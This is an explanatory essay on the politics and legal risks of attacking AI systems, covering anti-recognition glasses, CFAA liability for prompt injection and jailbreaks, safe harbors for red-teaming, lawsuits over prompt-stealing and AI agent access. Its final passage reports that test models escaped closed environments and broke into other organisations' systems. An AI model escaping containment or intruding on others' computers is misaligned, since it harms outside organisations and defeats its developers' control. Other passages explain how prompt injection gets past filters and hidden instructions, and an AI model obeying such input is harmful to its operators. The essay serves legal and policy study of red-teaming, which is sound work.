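Small samples matter less for showing that a recognition system has a flaw, since one person who fools it is enough, than for someone who could go to prison if the glasses fail. The review covers too few studies to describe the whole field, and its authors paid particular attention to research that had been in the news. But activists were most likely to have heard of those studies. The *New Yorker* had written at length about the "invisibility cloak", which its makers had tested on one person.

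The review also weakens the group's earlier work. The glasses tested on three people came from the research team that had earlier made the 3D-printed pair used as the example in both the 2018 paper and the arms race.

Albert and colleagues recommended testing on more people, especially those governments watch most closely, such as Black people, trans people and sex workers. They also wanted tests from different camera angles and fuller descriptions of methods, and they asked journals to make authors state the limits of their trials prominently. They recognised that researchers have little incentive to do this, because larger trials take time and a failed attack may be impossible to publish. Inexperienced researchers might also harm the vulnerable people they recruited.

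They admitted that better attacks would "work both ways", since people running from the police could use them too. They answered that individual freedom should count for more than the state's security concerns. People who trust the police more can accept all the review's findings about testing and still disagree.

Six years later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (August 2026), a survey of tools that protect people's images. They found that researchers still tested most of these tools against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that there was scarcely any evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. They class the original printed glasses as a "white-box" method, meaning that the designers had access to the system they were trying to fool, which a protester wouldn't normally have. They also warn that newer AI models can work out a person's location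 and social context from a picture even when face recognition fails, which is close to the last step of the arms race.

### Do researchers take sides?

The politics paper seems to have drawn little direct criticism. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) called it "very timely" and raised no objections. In a more substantial follow-up, Albert, Delano and Siva Kumar worked with Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL and asked why so few specialists in these attacks were building tools for people who resist AI systems.

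In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. For *Adversarial for Good* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues found 91 papers on attacks and defences among the 1,918 accepted, and read the 88 that included an impact statement. In 62, the authors treated making systems resistant to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Only 11 clearly didn't, and the other 15 were impossible to classify.

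The evidence is weaker for the group's other main claim, that most researchers in the field see attackers as bad and defenders as good. They found this view in only 38 of the 88 statements, while eight rejected it and 42 gave no indication either way. The statements may also be a poor guide to what researchers believe, because 58 of them mostly repeated the paper's conclusions and people who are required to write one may not think much about it. The figures do show that people who submitted work on attacks seldom asked in writing who might benefit if the attacks succeeded.

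*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) cites this study and also explores useful attacks, but it calls attacks "neutral tools" whose effects depend on context and intent. The group had rejected that kind of neutrality, arguing that machine learning tends to favour whoever has the most data and computing power, usually governments and large companies, so making it more secure tends to favour them too. Both views can be partly right. The same perturbation can help a protester or a thief, but if nearly everyone in the field works on stopping perturbations, the owners of the systems gain more than the people in front of the cameras.

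How much they gain depends on whether attackers have other ways in. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) expected attackers to get into most machine learning systems through ordinary insecure software rather than the mathematical attacks that researchers publish. A criminal gang can choose that easier route, but a protester who broke into a police server would be committing an obvious crime, so a pair of glasses may be their only realistic option, even if it's unreliable.

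## Can people who test AI systems be sued or prosecuted for hacking?

In 2020, the answer in the United States depended partly on which court heard the case. The CFAA's access provision applies to people who "exceed authorized access", meaning that they are allowed to use a computer but obtain information from it that they have no right to. Seven federal appeals courts had ruled on what the phrase covers, splitting four to three. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert, worked out what the split meant for people who attack machine learning systems.

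Four of the courts, whose regions include Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas, read the phrase to cover account holders who used their access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching the terms of service or some other agreement. The other three, whose regions include New York and California, read it to cover only account holders who got past a technical barrier to reach information that was closed to them. The same test of an AI system could therefore be a federal crime in Boston and lawful in San Francisco.

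### Eight attacks on an imaginary service

The four compared attacks by imagining a company that sells image recognition. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can send pictures and read the answers but can't see the model or its training data. The company's terms, modelled on Google's, forbid reverse engineering, disrupting the service, building databases from its content and making derivative works. The table shows whether the group thought each attack would violate the CFAA.

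| Attack | Access provision, narrow reading | Access provision, broad reading | Damage provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming (making a model do a different job) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before or during download | Yes | Yes | Possible |
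| Exploiting bugs in the software a model runs on | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the narrow reading, six of the eight fall outside the access provision because the customer only uses the service through its normal channels. The other two are much like ordinary break-ins. On the broad reading, most answers depend on the wording of the terms. A court might decide, for example, that copying a model by questioning it is "reverse engineering".

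None of the provisions covers evasion, though in 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues thought the damage provision might. Under the broad reading, evasion is not covered only because the hypothetical terms of service don't mention it. A company could write terms that forbid misleading inputs.

The Supreme Court was due to consider the split in *Van Buren v. United States*. The four predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading, because Congress wrote the Act to stop hacking and the broad reading would make criminals of millions of people who ignore terms of service.

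They also thought a narrow ruling would make AI systems more secure. Companies that couldn't rely on their terms would have to build real defences, and researchers would be less afraid to test the systems. Terms of service don't stop serious criminals, and the people most likely to obey them are researchers, so the four called sweeping terms "a legalistic form of security theater". A company that suffered a loss could still sue under state law, for instance for breach of contract.

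The point about who obeys the terms is the most persuasive, because it holds whether or not companies improve their defences in response. The point about contract law is less comforting for researchers, since the threat of a contract lawsuit can also deter testing.

### Gates up or down

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access.

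The Court described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular area within it, such as a file, folder or database. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) repeats an example from the ruling. Someone who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason, but might violate it by taking information from Folder X, which is closed to them.

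The four had predicted the result correctly, but the Court didn't go as far as they had hoped. In footnote eight, it declined to decide whether only technology can put information off limits under the Act or whether contracts and policies can too. The Congressional Research Service gave the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. Playing wouldn't violate the Act if it only broke a rule that the computer is for business, but it conceivably might if the employer had banned ever opening the games folder, even without a password on the folder.

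The law professor Paul Ohm expected that courts would rarely, if ever, find that violating terms of service was enough on its own for liability. In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, he pointed out that past cases had concerned why or how people used a system, and the Supreme Court had ruled out both as grounds for liability. He was less sure about a letter telling a particular person to stop, and argued that such letters perhaps should count. If he is right, violating the terms of service while testing a chatbot probably isn't a federal crime, but continuing after the company has written to object is riskier.

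The group's Black Hat talk that summer was titled *Smashing the ML Stack for Fun and Lawsuits*. SC Media reported that the speakers still thought it unclear whether extracting a model or its data through permitted queries would violate the access provision. They suggested that companies might do better to rely on contract law. Albert said that people who work on machine learning tend to assume attacks on it "must be illegal".

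### A chatbot that reveals its training data

In 2024, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney wrote about prompt injection in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against its developer's or operator's instructions. They used the term broadly to include what others call jailbreaking, which is getting a model to produce content its safety rules forbid.

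Suppose someone with an ordinary chatbot account types a message that makes the chatbot reveal private records from its training data. A filter checks the message, the operator's software adds hidden instructions, the model writes an answer, and a second filter checks the answer. The user has gotten past both filters and the hidden instructions using only the chat window.

If the user had broken in without an account, the access provision would clearly apply. Good intentions wouldn't help, because liability under the Act depends on whether the person meant to get in, not on their reasons. For an account holder, it depends on whether the records were in another "area" of the computer, and the three found support in *Van Buren* for both answers.

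In one passage, the Court refers to "entering" an area that the user's authorization doesn't cover. The account holder probably hasn't done that, because they typed into the same box as everybody else. The three compared this to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. But elsewhere the Court refers to obtaining information from "off limits" areas, without saying that the person must enter them. On that reading, getting the records out by conversation could be a violation, and a simple safety filter might make the records off limits.

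Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that the case for liability was reasonable but not definitive. The first reading seems closer to the Court's own examples, since a user either opens a folder or doesn't. A language model usually has no folder of training records to open, but it has learned from the records and sometimes reproduces parts of them.

The three also suggested that seeing a model as just a powerful database would widen liability, because it would then have no separate areas. Seeing it that way seems more likely to narrow liability. Van Buren won because he was allowed into the police database and no part of it was closed to him.

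The damage provision is less of a threat to this user. A typed prompt probably counts as a "command", but courts have generally held that revealing information doesn't damage a computer. A company suing under the CFAA would usually also need to show at least $5,000 in losses, and in *Van Buren* the Court indicated that those losses must come from technological harm.

A prompt carries more legal risk if it slows the service or corrupts its answers for other people. In one case, an appeals court found that a union had caused damage by flooding a company with calls and emails. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that making a model do a different job might also count as damage if it affected other users. In 2020 the group had treated this as damage whether or not it affected other users, although the model works normally for the next customer.

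### Is a prompt speech?

The three also considered whether the First Amendment could protect the user. Courts treat computer code as speech, but they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. A prompt in plain English looks more like ordinary speech. They thought a claim based on such a prompt would probably fail under the damage provision, because allowing it could restrict too much protected speech. But they acknowledged that a court might decide that a prompt works like code.

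Their closest precedent was a dispute between Boston's transit authority and MIT students who planned a talk at DEF CON about riding the subway for free. The authority argued that giving the talk would itself violate the damage provision. The judge indicated at a hearing that this reading was probably too broad, but the parties settled before he could write an opinion.

The subway case would help a researcher who publishes a flaw more than one who is still looking for it, because the students wanted to tell an audience something and a tester's prompt is meant to make a machine do something. The First Amendment argument also focuses on the damage provision, which probably doesn't cover the user in the training data example. That user's main risk comes from the access provision, where the argument is less developed.

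### The case for calling it hacking

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, is more confident that prompt injection is a crime. Kilovaty (2024) argued in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a chatbot's content restrictions are a code-based barrier, so someone who deliberately gets past them has accessed the computer without authorization. He argued that this applies even though the model generates the forbidden text instead of retrieving it from storage, because the user still obtains information.

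Kilovaty compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. This can expose private records. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the CFAA, considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty thought courts should treat prompt injection the same way.

The comparison works best when a chatbot is connected to private records and a prompt makes it retrieve someone else's. It works less well when a user gets a model to explain something dangerous that it learned from public websites. The operator didn't want the model to give that explanation, but it's hard to identify a closed area that the information came from. In *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), Kilovaty answered that the attacker reaches "portions of the AI" beyond what its developers authorized, which assumes that a model has such portions.

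Kerr's other views also complicate the argument. He distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", and Kilovaty admitted that it's hard to say which an AI safety filter is. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Kerr also thought footnote eight might mean that getting past a code barrier isn't always enough for liability.

Kilovaty wanted prosecutors to pursue only serious cases, such as generating malicious code or sexual images of children, and suggested that the content might matter more than the strength of the barrier. That seems sensible as policy, but it's a reason to pass a law about the content, because the access provision would treat a researcher and a criminal alike if they typed the same prompt.

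### Promises not to prosecute or sue

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must have security research as their only purpose, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that the policy "could change tomorrow", and it doesn't stop a company from suing. They pointed to a 2024 court filing in which OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright claim by the *New York Times*, said the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The filing showed how readily a company might describe unwelcome prompts as hacking. The Justice Department's definition is also limited to security, so it may not cover other useful research, such as checking whether a chatbot gives racist answers.

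Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed filling both gaps. They extended the idea of good-faith research to any unwanted behaviour that a company's rules normally forbid people to provoke, and asked AI companies for two commitments:

- A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws.
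- A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension, since someone who loses access can't continue the research even if no one sues.

Companies could let universities or non-profits decide who gets protected accounts, to stop criminals from claiming to be researchers. Or they could explain suspensions and let people appeal. More than 350 other researchers and experts signed a letter calling for similar protection.

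Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning. Longpre and co-authors relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues to assess the wider effect on research. Those discussions are good evidence that researchers worry about reprisals, but they can't show how much research never happens as a result.

The 2024 CFAA paper supports safe harbors, and its analysis helps explain why they could work. The Act's access provision depends on authorization, so a company that clearly permits a test has authorized the tester's access, which should also make the tester harder to prosecute. But a company can only permit testing of its own systems, and one with something to hide has little reason to do so. Albert and two co-authors therefore also wanted Congress to narrow the Act.

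### The first lawsuits

The lawsuits over prompt injection have so far involved business rivals. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It accused Pathway of making dozens of prompt injection attacks to learn how the system worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). The complaint included claims under the CFAA and copyright law, and for breach of contract.

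Pathway replied that its app came first. It also alleged that OpenEvidence opened Pathway accounts under false pretences to compare the two products, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. If that's true, both companies tested a rival's AI without permission.

The dispute ended without a ruling on prompts. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. OpenEvidence then settled with a third rival, so only the suit against Doximity remained. Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss it.

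Even a ruling on the Pathway allegations might not have helped ordinary account holders much. OpenEvidence said Pathway had used stolen credentials and impersonated a medical provider in Florida. A court could have decided that someone who got in that way had no authorization at all, without deciding whether a model has separate areas.

### When an AI agent does the hacking

AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which raises the question of who is accessing a computer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that logged into customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August.

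The judges held that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that their decision depended on how the software worked. The assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The result might differ for a more independent agent, or one that ran on the company's servers. The judges also left open claims under contract law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

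Under the ruling, a researcher who tells an AI agent to probe another company's chatbot may count as the person who accesses it, even if the agent chooses each step. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might." In June 2026 an executive order had told the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

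The ruling may also matter for prompt injections in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that somebody else's AI reads. Siva Kumar and two colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the innocent user, not the attacker, might be the one who accesses the computer. That user doesn't intend to break in, so the access provision may not apply to either person. A court could avoid this result by treating the user as the attacker's tool, but the three called that a novel theory.

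AI companies can also face these questions when they test their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests that it had accidentally left connected to the internet.

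Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggested in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a company could be liable if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it a route to the outside world. They relied on a part of the CFAA that punishes recklessly causing damage. However, that part applies only to someone who first "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, so recklessness about the damage isn't enough.

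The three lawyers cited the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though the program spread without further instructions from him. But Morris designed his program to spread to other people's computers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which makes it harder to argue that the company meant them to enter other people's computers.
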